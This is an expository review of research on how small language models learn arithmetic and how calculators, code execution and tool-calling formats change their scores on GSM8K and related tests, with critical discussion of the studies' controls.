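When the exercises replaced some of the general examples, keeping the amount of text the same, they still raised scores on short problems by about 10 points or more, but the GSM8K score fell below the score without exercises. Calculation was evidently a large obstacle for this model on short problems. On GSM8K, losing the general examples seems to have hurt the model more than the arithmetic practice helped it.

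The exercises also made the model less sensitive to changed numbers. On new versions of 100 GSM8K problems, the model trained without exercises lost 44% of its original score, while the model trained with them lost 26%. This agrees with the evidence that scores fall partly because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

### How the sums are written

A model's success on new sums depends partly on the format of its training examples. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* by training small networks from scratch on addition in four formats. The plain format is the usual one, such as 128 + 367 = 495. The reversed format gives the digits of the answer backwards, as 594. The other two include written steps, with one giving only the digit sums and carries and the other giving more detailed working.

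The networks never reached 100% accuracy with the plain format. They did better with the other three formats and needed fewer examples. Reversing the answer helps because the model can write the units first, and each later digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous one. Written steps reduced the number of examples needed but made each example much longer, so they did not necessarily reduce the total amount of training text.

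These results held only for numbers of the lengths in the training data. The networks failed on longer numbers, and those trained with written steps left out a digit at random. Lee and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned an accurate way of adding numbers of familiar lengths, but not the algorithm of addition.

Later work supports the view that networks don't learn addition the way it is taught in school. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that models learn the leading digit of a sum first and the units last, the reverse of column addition. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a model trained on five-digit sums learned each digit of the answer independently. The researchers say its method combines digit sums and carries. A model can therefore learn the parts of column addition without learning to apply them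 in the usual order.

Writing out the working still makes a large difference. When it does this, the multiplication model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reaches 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps. The researchers made it answer directly in their main experiments because they wanted to study calculation inside the network, and written working would have moved that calculation into the text.

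### A false answer among correct ones

A single model can both memorise and calculate. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this by teaching a network some false sums. The network had four layers and roughly 3 million parameters, and it trained on 40,000 additions of numbers between 1000 and 4999. For 5% of them, the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that was wrong in every digit. One false example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). No rule of addition gives 7143, so the network could only memorise it.

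By the end of training, the network gave the false answers almost every time, including on 10,000 new sums from the same range. The 40,000 training examples cover only 0.25% of the 16 million possible pairs, so it had clearly done more than memorise answers. But the new numbers were no larger than those in training, so the experiment does not show whether the network's method would work on five-digit numbers.

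More surprisingly, after 4,000 training steps the network answered nearly all the falsely labelled sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to give the memorised answers only after about step 5,000. Even then, Du and colleagues found traces of the calculation after the third layer, where the network's top-ranked first digit was the correct one for about 50% of the falsely labelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. After the fourth and last layer, it was almost always the memorised digit.

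The researchers found that memorising a false sum slightly altered the activity of neurons that the network already used for addition. The network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. The activation of one neuron that normally responds to sums in this range fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums changed little. When the researchers restored the earlier activations, the network largely lost its memorised answers but remained accurate on new sums.

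In Du and colleagues' network, memorised answers and general addition share many components, so a crude edit could easily damage both. But a precise enough intervention removed the memorised answers and left the addition intact. This is relevant to removing weights for memorised text.

A false answer to a four-digit sum also does little harm to the model's other answers. A false fact about adding two digits would do much more damage in a model that adds column by column, but the experiment does not test such errors.

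### Models that are large enough to memorise

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found that a small network solved arithmetic problems withheld from its training data that larger networks got wrong. They trained four networks on single-digit addition and subtraction, withholding four of the 200 possible problems: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest network, with about 1,460 parameters, answered each of them correctly in all ten attempts. The three larger networks, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, answered every training problem correctly but always got the withheld problems wrong. Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps did not help.

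A separate experiment trained the same networks on 50 capital cities. The smallest scored 8.2% and the rest scored 100%. Barron and White interpret the two results as a trade-off, in which a network too small to store all the answers has to find a pattern and a larger one does not.

Four problems are very few, though. The smallest network's score was also the best of many checks during training, on a test that included the withheld problems. The network got 0% of additions right with numbers up to 19, excluding sums of two single digits. It had never seen a two-digit number to the left of an equals sign, so the unfamiliar layout may explain some of this failure, but it had not learned a procedure that extends to larger numbers.

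A large network does not necessarily memorise, either. Du and colleagues' network had hundreds of times as many parameters as the second smallest in this experiment, and it solved new sums almost perfectly. It was trained on 38,000 correct examples, compared with 196 here. A network's size relative to the variety of its training data probably matters more than its size alone. Language models with billions of parameters have been trained on a vast number of sums, so this experiment gives no reason to expect them to memorise rather than calculate.

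*Arithmetic with Language Models* tested a larger gap in the training data. A network with 701,000 parameters learned to add numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. The researchers withheld all 4,096 pairs in which both numbers were between 32 and 95, a quarter of the total. The network still got 93.7% of these sums right, compared with 100% when the withheld pairs were chosen at random.

The researchers then withheld 4,096 pairs with similar binary digits but widely scattered values, and accuracy was again 100%. A network that worked digit by digit should have done well on both gaps. The result suggests that this network partly treats numbers as quantities and estimates the answer from nearby examples, which is harder in the middle of a large gap. Both gaps lay within the range of the training numbers, so neither tests how the network handles longer numbers.

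### Teaching calculation from left to right

A model can avoid predicting carries by writing the answer in reverse, or by writing from the left and correcting earlier digits when a carry arrives. Indonesian schools have used a method of the second kind, called GASING. To add 147 and 293, a pupil first adds the hundreds and gets 3. The tens make 13, so the pupil changes the 3 to 4 and writes 3, which gives 43. The units make 10, so the second digit changes from 3 to 4 and a 0 follows, which gives 440.

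Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch to write out this method in Indonesian. The training data had 90,000 problems in the four basic operations with numbers of up to three digits, less than 5% of the 2,001,000 possible problems. The model correctly solved over 80% of 10,000 other problems from the same range, which shows that it can handle new combinations of numbers of this size. The test did not measure how well it handles longer numbers.

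Early in training, the model already passed information between steps in the right order. Lumbantobing and Situngkir showed this by blocking its access to one earlier step at a time, which harmed its predictions more when the procedure needed that step. But the model got many results within steps wrong, mostly in calculations with small digits, and carried these errors through to its final answer. Accuracy then rose from under 10% to about 60% as these calculations improved.

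At that early stage, the model had learned much of the procedure but lacked the number facts to carry it out. This is the clearest case of errors caused by missing facts among these training studies. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare the later improvement to mental arithmetic, in which a person recalls a simple result without working it out. This interpretation is plausible for single digits, but they showed only that the correct digit became easier to read from the model's internal signals. A small calculation inside the network could have the same effect.

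The study is weaker evidence for teaching models to work from left to right, because it compares the model with other language models, some of them larger, but not with an identical model trained on ordinary column addition or reversed answers. Either method might have worked about as well with the same number of written steps.

### Learned steps and a supplied procedure

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, separates number facts from procedure more sharply by training a model on the small steps of arithmetic and leaving the rest to ordinary code. The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters and can read images, with an added set of 10.2 million trained weights. The code lays out a problem on a grid, like squared paper, and shows the model three cells at a time. For addition, these are the carry and the two digits in a column:

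| Column in 147 + 293 | Carry | Digits | Model's output | Code writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | blank | 7 and 3 | 10 | 0, carry 1 |
| Tens | 1 | 4 and 9 | 14 | 4, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

The model receives only a limited input at each step, so it needs to learn only a finite list of cases. Addition has 242 entries, of which 200 are sums of two digits, with or without a carry, and the rest are cases with blank cells. Multiplication adds 1,553 entries. Subtraction and the extra steps for division bring the total to 2,446.

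The model learns the results and the carries, and in multiplication it also learns which operation comes next. The code aligns the digits, moves the view, stores what the model has written and controls the outer loop of division. The code sometimes copies digits but never computes a digit of the result. It therefore handles much of the work that usually causes trouble on long sums, such as keeping columns aligned and remembering carries.

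Before this training, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 steps right, and those 12 only required copying a digit. The three-cell images were unfamiliar to it, so this score is a poor measure of the number facts it knew. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it got 158 of the remaining 2,380 steps right, and it could already solve some multiplications in ordinary text.

### Why a finite check is enough

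If the model gets every step on the list right, its answers are right for problems of any length, because each step leaves the correct digits on the sheet for the next. Mohsenvand proved this with the proof checker Lean, then tested all 2,446 steps on a laptop, and the model got every one right. The proof assumes that the code follows a correct procedure and shows the model only views that are on the list.

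It is essential that the model has no access to other context, because Mohsenvand also proved that if each step can depend on the steps before it, as in a chain of thought, a model could pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer sum.

A model that had learned one of the 200 digit sums incorrectly would get about 99% of 1,000-digit additions wrong, because each digit sum comes up about five times in a typical addition of that length.

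Mohsenvand compared the system with ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | All problems (of 220) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | 20-digit products (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad (0.8 billion parameters) | 220 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 19 | 20 |
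| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no chain of thought | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Sketchpad's lead of three problems over GPT-6.1 Sol is too small to matter, since each model attempted each problem only once. The comparison also favours Sketchpad, because the other models had to organise the whole calculation themselves. Comparing Sketchpad with its base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is more useful. The base model solved 15 of the two-digit products, 8 of the four-digit products and none of the sums, even those with ten digits. With a chain of thought, it solved only 3 problems and ran out of tokens on all the others.

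A model of this size can evidently learn every digit fact and carry that long arithmetic requires. Sketchpad also shows that memorisation need not limit a model to familiar sums. Its model trained on all 2,446 steps and could have memorised every one, yet the complete system adds numbers so long that nobody could list all the possible sums. But Sketchpad adds both the learned steps and the outside code, so the experiment does not show which of these its base model lacked more.

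The benefit did not extend to word problems. Mohsenvand trained another version to hold a conversation and use the sheet for calculations when needed. On 1,069 GSM8K problems not used in its development, it solved 49.1%, while the base model solved 54.9%, a loss of 5.8 points with a standard error of 1.7.

The trained model solved fewer problems than the base model whether or not it used the sheet. It solved 327 of the 619 problems on which it used the sheet, compared with 368 for the base model, and 198 of the other 450, compared with 219. The sheet's arithmetic is exact, so the errors in the first group must lie mainly in what the model entered or in how it used the results. As with GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large after practice on bare sums, training that improved the arithmetic seems to have made the model worse at the other parts of solving a problem.

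## How calculators are added and how much they help

Training a small model to calculate better can make it worse at the rest of a word problem. Researchers can instead have an ordinary program do the calculation. How much this helps depends on the model and on the numbers in the problem. In 2022 and 2023, a calculator roughly doubled the GSM8K scores of several small models. By 2026, a model with half a billion parameters scored no higher on GSM8K with a calculator than without one, but the calculator more than doubled its score on similar problems with awkward decimals.

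### Four ways to connect a calculator

The four usual designs differ in when the program runs and in how much the model has to do to use it. The baker's problem illustrates these differences. Its correct solution is 6 × 24 = 144 and 144 − 58 = 86. The faulty solution has 6 × 24 = 134, which leads to 134 − 58 = 76.

The simplest design corrects the arithmetic after the model has finished its solution. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, used a program that works through the equations in order. It recalculates the left side of each equation, writes the result on the right and carries it into later equations. In their example, a model writes 5 + 5 = 11 and then 11 × 2 = 22, and the program changes both 11s to 10 and the 22 to 20. In the baker's problem, it would change 134 to 144 in both equations and get 86.

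The program doesn't pass the corrected number back to the model, so the correction comes too late if a wrong result has already changed the model's plan. But recomputing is very useful for research because it gives the same solution two scores, one before the correction and one after. Any difference between them must come from the arithmetic or from the way the program handles the equations.

Cobbe and colleagues used a calculator to fill in results while the model was writing. In GSM8K's solutions, most calculations are repeated inside double angle brackets, as in <<4*2=8>>, and a model trained on these solutions learns to write the brackets too. When the model writes <<6*24=, a program evaluates the expression and inserts 144. The model then continues from the correct result instead of writing its own, which might have been 134.

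Cobbe and colleagues used fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model to add these annotations after other people had written GSM8K's solutions. This method rarely produced wrong annotations, but it missed some lines that could have been annotated. The program can only correct what the model marks. In one problem, Jeff and Brad share $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A model with 175 billion parameters correctly reached 5x = 100, but then put only 25 in the brackets instead of 100/5. The program returned 25, and the model gave Jeff $100 instead of $80.

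In the next design, the model has to call a calculator for each result. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, trained models to write an expression between two tags that mark it as a calculator call. When the model writes the closing tag, a program adds the result to the text and the model continues. For the baker's problem, the model would write 6*24 and receive 144, then write 144-58 and receive 86. This design is similar to overwriting, since the model has to mark its calculations in both. The main difference is that Cobbe and colleagues' program lets the model write its own result if the expression fails, while in this design only the calculator supplies results.

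A model may also not call the calculator it is given. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) used a prompt that let models either solve an arithmetic problem directly or call a calculator. The prompt worked for Qwen3 models, but a Gemma 3 model never called the calculator until the last line was reworded.

Finally, the model can write its whole solution as a program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, prompted models to do this in Python and ran the program at the end. For the baker's problem, it might look like this:

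```
trays = 6
rolls_per_tray = 24
rolls_sold = 58
rolls_baked = trays * rolls_per_tray
answer = rolls_baked - rolls_sold
```

The model writes no results here, so it cannot write 134. It also does not have to copy 144 into the next step, because the name `rolls_baked` stands for it. However, the model has to plan the whole solution without seeing any intermediate result.

### Which errors each design repairs

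The table applies each design to four possible errors in the baker's problem. In the last, the model gets 144 but miscopies it as 114 in the next step.

| Error | Recomputing | Overwriting | Calling | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result (6 × 24 = 134) | Repaired | Prevented if the model marks it | Prevented if the model calls | Prevented |
| Wrong operation (144 + 58) | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
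| Number miscopied from the question (85 for 58) | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Earlier result miscopied (114 − 58) | Remains | Remains | Remains | Prevented |
| **Extra skill the model needs** | Writing equations that a program can read | Marking each calculation | Deciding to call, writing a valid call, using the result | Writing working code, planning without seeing results |

However a calculator is added to a model, it does not correct errors in the model's method. In the study by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model with a calculator had to work out how much food a kennel's dogs need in a week. The kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms a day each, and 2 bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms a day each. The model wrote 5 × 7 = 35, 2 × 7 = 14 and 35 + 14 = 49. Each result is correct, but the model counted only one German Shepherd and left out how much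 a bulldog eats. The right answer is 147 kilograms.

A model that chooses the right method may still get the problem wrong if it writes a faulty calculator call or a program that crashes. A score with a calculator therefore measures both the choice of method and the ability to use that particular calculator design.

### Gains from 2022 to 2024

Cobbe and colleagues trained all their models with the calculator, so their results do not show how much it helped. Later studies give scores with and without one. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Li and Lu, 2024) also used the overwriting design. The table shows GSM8K scores. T5 XXL is slightly above the small range, and PaLM and Codex are large models for comparison.

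| Model | Design | Without calculator | With calculator | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (0.7 billion) | Calling | 17.0% | 34.2% | 17.2 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | Calling | 19.2% | 39.6% | 20.4 |
| Flan-XL (3 billion) | Calling | 24.2% | 39.4% | 15.2 |
| T5 XXL (11 billion) | Recomputing | 22.0% | 38.2% | 16.2 |
| Llama 1 (7 billion) | Overwriting | 35.9% | 40.0% | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Overwriting | 41.6% | 45.1% | 3.5 |
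| PaLM (540 billion) | Recomputing | 56.9% | 58.6% | 1.7 |
| Codex | Whole program | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 |

Models that already scored well without a calculator generally gained less from one. The cleanest comparison is between the two models that Magister and colleagues tested, because recomputing changes only the arithmetic. T5 XXL had learned from 5,337 correct solutions written by PaLM. Without a calculator, it solved only about 58% of the problems that it could solve with one. For PaLM, the figure was 97%. If a typical problem takes three calculations, the formula s · pᵏ gives an accuracy per calculation of about 83% for T5 XXL and about 99% for PaLM.

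Magister and colleagues also trained T5 XXL on smaller samples of PaLM's solutions:

| Solutions in training | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | 6.3% | 12.3% |
| 1,067 | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| 5,337 | 22.0% | 38.2% |

Training on 25 times as many solutions tripled the score with a calculator, but accuracy per calculation, by the same formula, rose only from about 80% to 83%. The extra solutions evidently made the model much better at choosing a method but improved its arithmetic very little.

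The smallest models in the study benefited too. T5 Small, with about 60 million parameters, did better with written steps and a calculator than a T5 XXL trained to give only the final answer (8.1%). Much of the improvement came from the written steps, since T5 Base, with 220 million parameters, matched that score using written steps but no calculator. The results for T5 Large are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues list its score with a calculator as 22.2%, and T5 XXL, which is about 14 times as large, scored almost the same without one.

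Recomputing can introduce errors. On the short word problems of ASDiv, it lowered PaLM's score from 73.9% to 72.6%. Correcting the arithmetic could occasionally change an answer that was right by luck, but the program may also have misread some equations. The style of the solutions a model learns from also seems to matter. When T5 XXL learned from GSM8K's human-written solutions instead of PaLM's, the calculator raised its score only from 19.9% to 27.0%. Magister and colleagues do not explain the smaller gain, but the model may have learned to write equations in a style that the program could not read as easily.

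The gains that Kadlčík and colleagues report are harder to attribute to the calculator, because they compare two separately trained versions of each model. The calculator version was trained on more than 300,000 solutions containing calculator calls, and the other version was trained on the original datasets. The largest of these datasets, Ape210K, gives each solution as one nested expression, which Kadlčík and colleagues split into single steps for the calculator version. That version may have had more practice at working step by step. On Ape210K, T5-Large scored 19.0% without the calculator and 53.1% with it, its largest gain on any of the six test sets.

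A calculator can add little when a model seldom learns to use it. In AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice problems, the training solutions contained only 1.6 calculator calls on average. Two of the three models gained almost nothing on its test problems, and Kadlčík and colleagues found that the models used the calculator inconsistently.

Wang and colleagues trained Flan-T5 models on GSM8K and then on the models' own solutions that reached the right answer. Flan-T5-Large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 30.8% after the first stage and up to 40.0% after the second, both with a calculator. They report that accuracy was markedly lower without the calculator at every stage. Part of the reason may be that a model that miscalculates sometimes reaches the right answer through wrong steps and is then trained on those steps.

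Gangwar, Bhat and Kani offer a rough comparison for the first stage. Without a calculator, the same model scored 12.9% after training on almost the same human-written solutions, and 17.1% with extra training on plain arithmetic problems. Both are far below the 30.8% that Wang and colleagues got with a calculator. The two studies used different training settings, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain fully. The gains for Llama 1 and Llama 2 also come from comparing separate studies, since Wang and colleagues took the scores without a calculator from earlier work.

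### Larger numbers, larger gains

Gao and colleagues suspected that GSM8K makes arithmetic look easier than it is, because half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. They made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. On this version, Codex, a large OpenAI model for writing code, scored 23.1% with a chain of thought and 61.2% when it wrote programs, a gain of about 38 percentage points, compared with about 6 on the original problems.

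To see whether the large numbers had also disrupted the reasoning, Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of Codex's written solutions. Each pair answered the same problem, once with small numbers and once with large ones. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so Codex had probably just miscalculated. Method errors may have occurred in the other nine, and may also explain some of the fall in the program score from 72.0% to 61.2%. This agrees with the evidence, from changing the numbers in problems, that large values cause many calculation errors and some method errors.

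However, using a program changes more than how the arithmetic is done. Codex was trained extensively on code, so it may also have produced better solution steps in Python than in prose. The earlier test of phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) was a fairer comparison because the prose and Python versions had the same layout. Python again helped far more with the larger numbers.

### A half-billion-parameter model in 2026

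The clearest recent results come from Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights to write calculator calls. They compared it with the original model on three tests:

| Model | Bare arithmetic | GSM8K | GSM8K with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no calculator | 37.7% | 50.0% | 13.4% |
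| Trained to call a calculator | 99.98% | 49.0% | 32.4% |

The bare arithmetic test has single sums, such as 423 + 15,000, with numbers of up to 100 million and sometimes two decimal places. It mainly tests whether the model can turn a question into a calculator call. In one version, 61% of the questions contained the expression in a form the model could copy straight into the calculator.

For the third test, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rewrote every GSM8K problem. It moved the stories from schools and children to workplaces, and replaced round numbers with realistic ones, so that $20 might become $19.89. It was instructed to keep the same number of steps and use only the four basic operations.

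The original model's score on GSM8K stayed level even with near-perfect arithmetic, which suggests that most of its failures had causes other than calculation errors. The model was evidently able to use a calculator in a word problem, since its score rose by 19 points on the version with decimals. GSM8K's own numbers are much easier. A calculator doesn't help a model that already gets 6 × 3 right, but it can help with 6.15 × 19.89.

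Other systems show the same pattern. Flamant and colleagues also trained a version in which one copy of the model passes each calculation to a second copy that has the calculator. This system scored 46.7% on GSM8K and 31.1% on the GSM8K version with decimals. Chung and Toshniwal found that recomputing Llama 3.1 8B's equations made almost no difference to its GSM8K score either.

Qwen2.5-0.5B without a calculator outscored every T5 model that had one, including T5-Large, which has more parameters and whose score doubled with a calculator. The difference must come largely from how the models were designed and trained, so a finding about small models from 2022 may not hold for a newer model of the same size.

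Even with exact arithmetic from a calculator on both, the model scored about 17 points lower on the decimal version than on GSM8K. The decimal version's workplace stories may be harder to follow, and long decimals give the model more digits to copy. Some of the official answers are also wrong. Flamant and colleagues flagged about 2% of the answers in the training problems, mostly because of rounding.

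### Separating the calculator from the training

The original model had neither the calculator nor the extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the calculator's effect. Flamant and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each test. For each of the two word-problem tests, the model trained for eight passes on about 7,000 of its own solutions, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had corrected the errors and inserted calculator calls. The gain on the decimal version could therefore come partly from practice on similar problems with corrected reasoning.

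On GSM8K, the same training could have hidden a benefit from the calculator. If the calculator corrected the answers to 5% of the problems but the training made the model choose the wrong method on another 6%, the score would fall by 1 point, as it did. This is plausible because training on arithmetic has lowered the GSM8K scores of several other small models.

The model may also have had less to learn from GSM8K's training problems than from the decimal ones. Before this training, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 71.8% of GSM8K's training problems but only 50.0% of its test problems. For the decimal version, the figures were almost equal (13.6% and 13.4%). The most likely explanation is that the model had already seen GSM8K's training problems when its developers trained it. If so, more practice on them would have helped little, while the decimal problems were new to it. Some of the contrast between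 the flat GSM8K score and the 19-point gain on the decimal version would then be due to this difference in training rather than to the numbers in the problems.

The obvious control is a twin that trains on the same corrected solutions, including the calls, but has no calculator and must write each result itself. Flamant and colleagues did not train one for the model that writes calls, but they did for the system that is the main subject of their paper. It joins two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, only one of which has the calculator, and they exchange information through their hidden states instead of through text. The table shows three versions of this pair:

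| Joined pair | Bare arithmetic | GSM8K | GSM8K with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with a calculator | 95.7% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| Trained and tested without one | 46.2% | 35.0% | 7.1% |
| Trained with a calculator, tested without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 4.6% |

The first two rows differ mainly in the calculator. It added 49.5 points on bare arithmetic and 7.9 on the decimal version, where it doubled the score. On GSM8K it added only 1.2 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Comparing these rows gives better evidence than the comparison with the original model that calculation matters little on GSM8K and a good deal on harder numbers.

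Even so, joining the two copies lowered the GSM8K score from 50.0% to about 36%. The pair fails on many problems that the original model can solve, and a calculator might have helped more on those. A simpler check, which requires no training, would be to recompute the equations in the original model's solutions, as Magister and colleagues did for T5 XXL.

Switching off the calculator in the trained pair, as in the last row of the table, is a misleading test of whether the pair needs help with arithmetic. The GSM8K score fell by 9 points, but much of that loss occurred because the pair had learned to rely on a calculator. Without one, 41% of its GSM8K answers did not end properly, and nearly all of these trailed off into long runs of blank space. The pair trained without a calculator did much better.

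### Programs for medical formulas

Changing only the prompt also avoids the training confound. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, did this with 1,100 medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function. They gave each model the patient's notes, the formula and the correct inputs. The model either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a Python program to do it.

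| Model | Own arithmetic | Program | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 53.0% | 57.1% | +4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 31.4% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 75.3% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.5% | 90.5% | +7.1 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 10. Writing programs reduced its wrong answers from 28.0% to 18.0%, but another 6.7% of its attempts gave no valid answer. A program that runs can also contain mistakes. The remaining errors that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined included unit conversions the model had invented and scores taken from the wrong row of a table.

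Qwen2.5 7B gained far more from being given the formula and values than from using a program, since exact arithmetic helps little when the formula and values are wrong. With programs, its score fell from 75.3% to 28.0% when it had to recall the formula and find the values in the notes.

### A calculator for Countdown

Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, involves much more trial and error than a word problem. In August 2026, *Learning to Use Tools* reported that a model trained on worked solutions solved 26.4% of 1,024 new puzzles on its first attempt without a calculator and 35.8% with one. The study does not state the model's size.

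The researchers then added reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on puzzles and the training rewards correct answers. After 100 steps, the model scored 50.6% without a calculator and 56.6% with one, a gain of 6 points. After 200 steps, the version with a calculator scored 60.7%, about 10 points above the version without one, but the latter had only 100 steps of training with reinforcement learning.

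The two versions were also trained on different worked solutions. For the calculator version, the researchers looked for wrong arithmetic and wrong answers in the original solutions. They corrected the working up to that point, inserted a calculator call and had a model finish the solution. If none of the model's attempts reached the target, they used the answer from an exact solver. The calculator version therefore learned from solutions with fewer errors, which may explain some of its 9-point lead after this stage.

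The model also used the calculator sparingly, making about one call per attempt after reinforcement learning, although a single attempt can contain more than a dozen sums. In one puzzle, the player must make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. The version without a calculator failed in all 16 attempts, and the version with one succeeded in 4. In the successful attempt that the researchers print, the model found 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 ÷ 2 = 44 by itself, then used the calculator to confirm the answer. The calculator corrected no errors in this attempt, which succeeded because the model tried a better combination of numbers.

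Checking an answer in this way is more useful in Countdown than in a word problem, because the model knows the target. If the calculator returns 40 when the target is 44, the model can tell that its expression is wrong and try another. In the baker's problem, the model can't tell from a result of 202 for 144 + 58 that it should have subtracted.

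## What a calculator score leaves out

A small model can solve fewer problems with a calculator than without one, even though the calculator never gets a sum wrong. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, solved 85.4% of one set of GSM8K problems with a plain chain of thought but only 52.1% with a calculator. The model was the same in both runs, so the drop must come from the way it had to work. A calculator score therefore measures the model, the prompt format and the tool together.

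The earlier formula for accuracy without a calculator, s · pᵏ, needs two changes to describe this. Let s′ be the chance that the model picks the right method when it works in the tool's format. Let t be the chance that it gets one calculation done through the tool, by making a valid call and using the result correctly. Then

accuracy with a tool ≈ s′ · tᵏ

A model that chooses the right method for 70% of problems (s = 0.7) and gets each arithmetic step right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) solves 57% of four-step problems by itself. If the tool format doesn't affect its choice of method but it handles only 93% of calls properly, it solves 52% with a perfect calculator, 5 points fewer than without the calculator. If it handles every call properly but the format lowers its rate of choosing the right method to 60% (s′ = 0.6), it solves 60%, a gain of 3 points. Removing the arithmetic errors alone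 would have added 13.

### The tool-use tax

The scores for Qwen3-4B come from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*. They took 500 GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o mini make four more versions of each by adding distracting sentences. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The added sentences give general background on selling clips, repeat the facts in other words, describe other people selling clips, or report vague rumours about Natalia's sales.

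To find out where the calculator run lost accuracy, the researchers moved from plain chain of thought to full calculator use in three steps. They first changed only the prompt format, then added calls to a dummy calculator that returned no useful result, and finally made the calculator work. The table gives average scores over all five versions of the problems. GPT-4.1-mini is an OpenAI model of undisclosed size.

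| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls to a dummy calculator | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Calls to a real calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that always returns the final answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

For Qwen3-4B, the breakdown in percentage points is

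−0.6 (format) − 54.2 (calling) + 21.4 (real results) = −33.4

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure a "tool-use tax". In their interpretation, the calculator's results raise Qwen3-4B's score by 21 points, but the calling procedure lowers it by more than twice as much. The format alone lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 12.8 points.

Distractions explain little of this weakness, although the paper presents it as one that appears when problems contain distracting text. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B solved 91.0% with a chain of thought and 51.2% with the calculator. This 39.8-point gap is wider than the gap on any of the four distracting versions, because the added sentences lowered the chain-of-thought scores while the calculator scores stayed roughly the same.

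The calculator helped with some problems. The published percentages imply that, in 2,500 attempts, the model was right only with the calculator about 117 times and right only with a chain of thought 951 times. Those 117 are nearly a third of the problems it missed with a chain of thought, though it might have solved some of them on a second attempt without any tool.

### Problems with the breakdown

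The dummy calculator exaggerates both the harm from calling a calculator and the benefit of real results. The prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. In the baker's problem, a model that followed this instruction would enter 6 × 24 − 58, get nothing useful back and have no answer to give. Part of the 54.2-point loss is therefore due to missing results, which a working calculator would supply. Restoring those results then counts towards the real calculator's measured benefit.

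If missing results account for 20 points, calling the calculator actually lowers the score by 34.2 points and correct results raise it by only 1.4. The true number of points due to missing results is unknown, but it cancels out when the two effects are added, so the experiment supports only their combined effect, a loss of 32.8 points. A better control would have the model write each call in the usual format and then fill in the result itself. Any improvement with a real calculator would then come from correct results.

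The two prompts also differed in when the model could reason. The chain-of-thought prompt instructed it to think step by step before writing anything else. The calculator prompt specified the calls first, then the answer, then a brief explanation. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.4 calls per problem, although GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so it must often have put several steps into one expression or stopped too early. Small models depend heavily on written steps, so some of the "tax" may come from losing them.

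A further experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge when the model was about to answer too soon, and then made the model call the calculator again. On 250 held-out problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. When the model also had to reason in words before the new call, it scored 74.9%. That closed about three quarters of the gap between its original score and the 82.6% it reached with a chain of thought, without any change to the model or the calculator.

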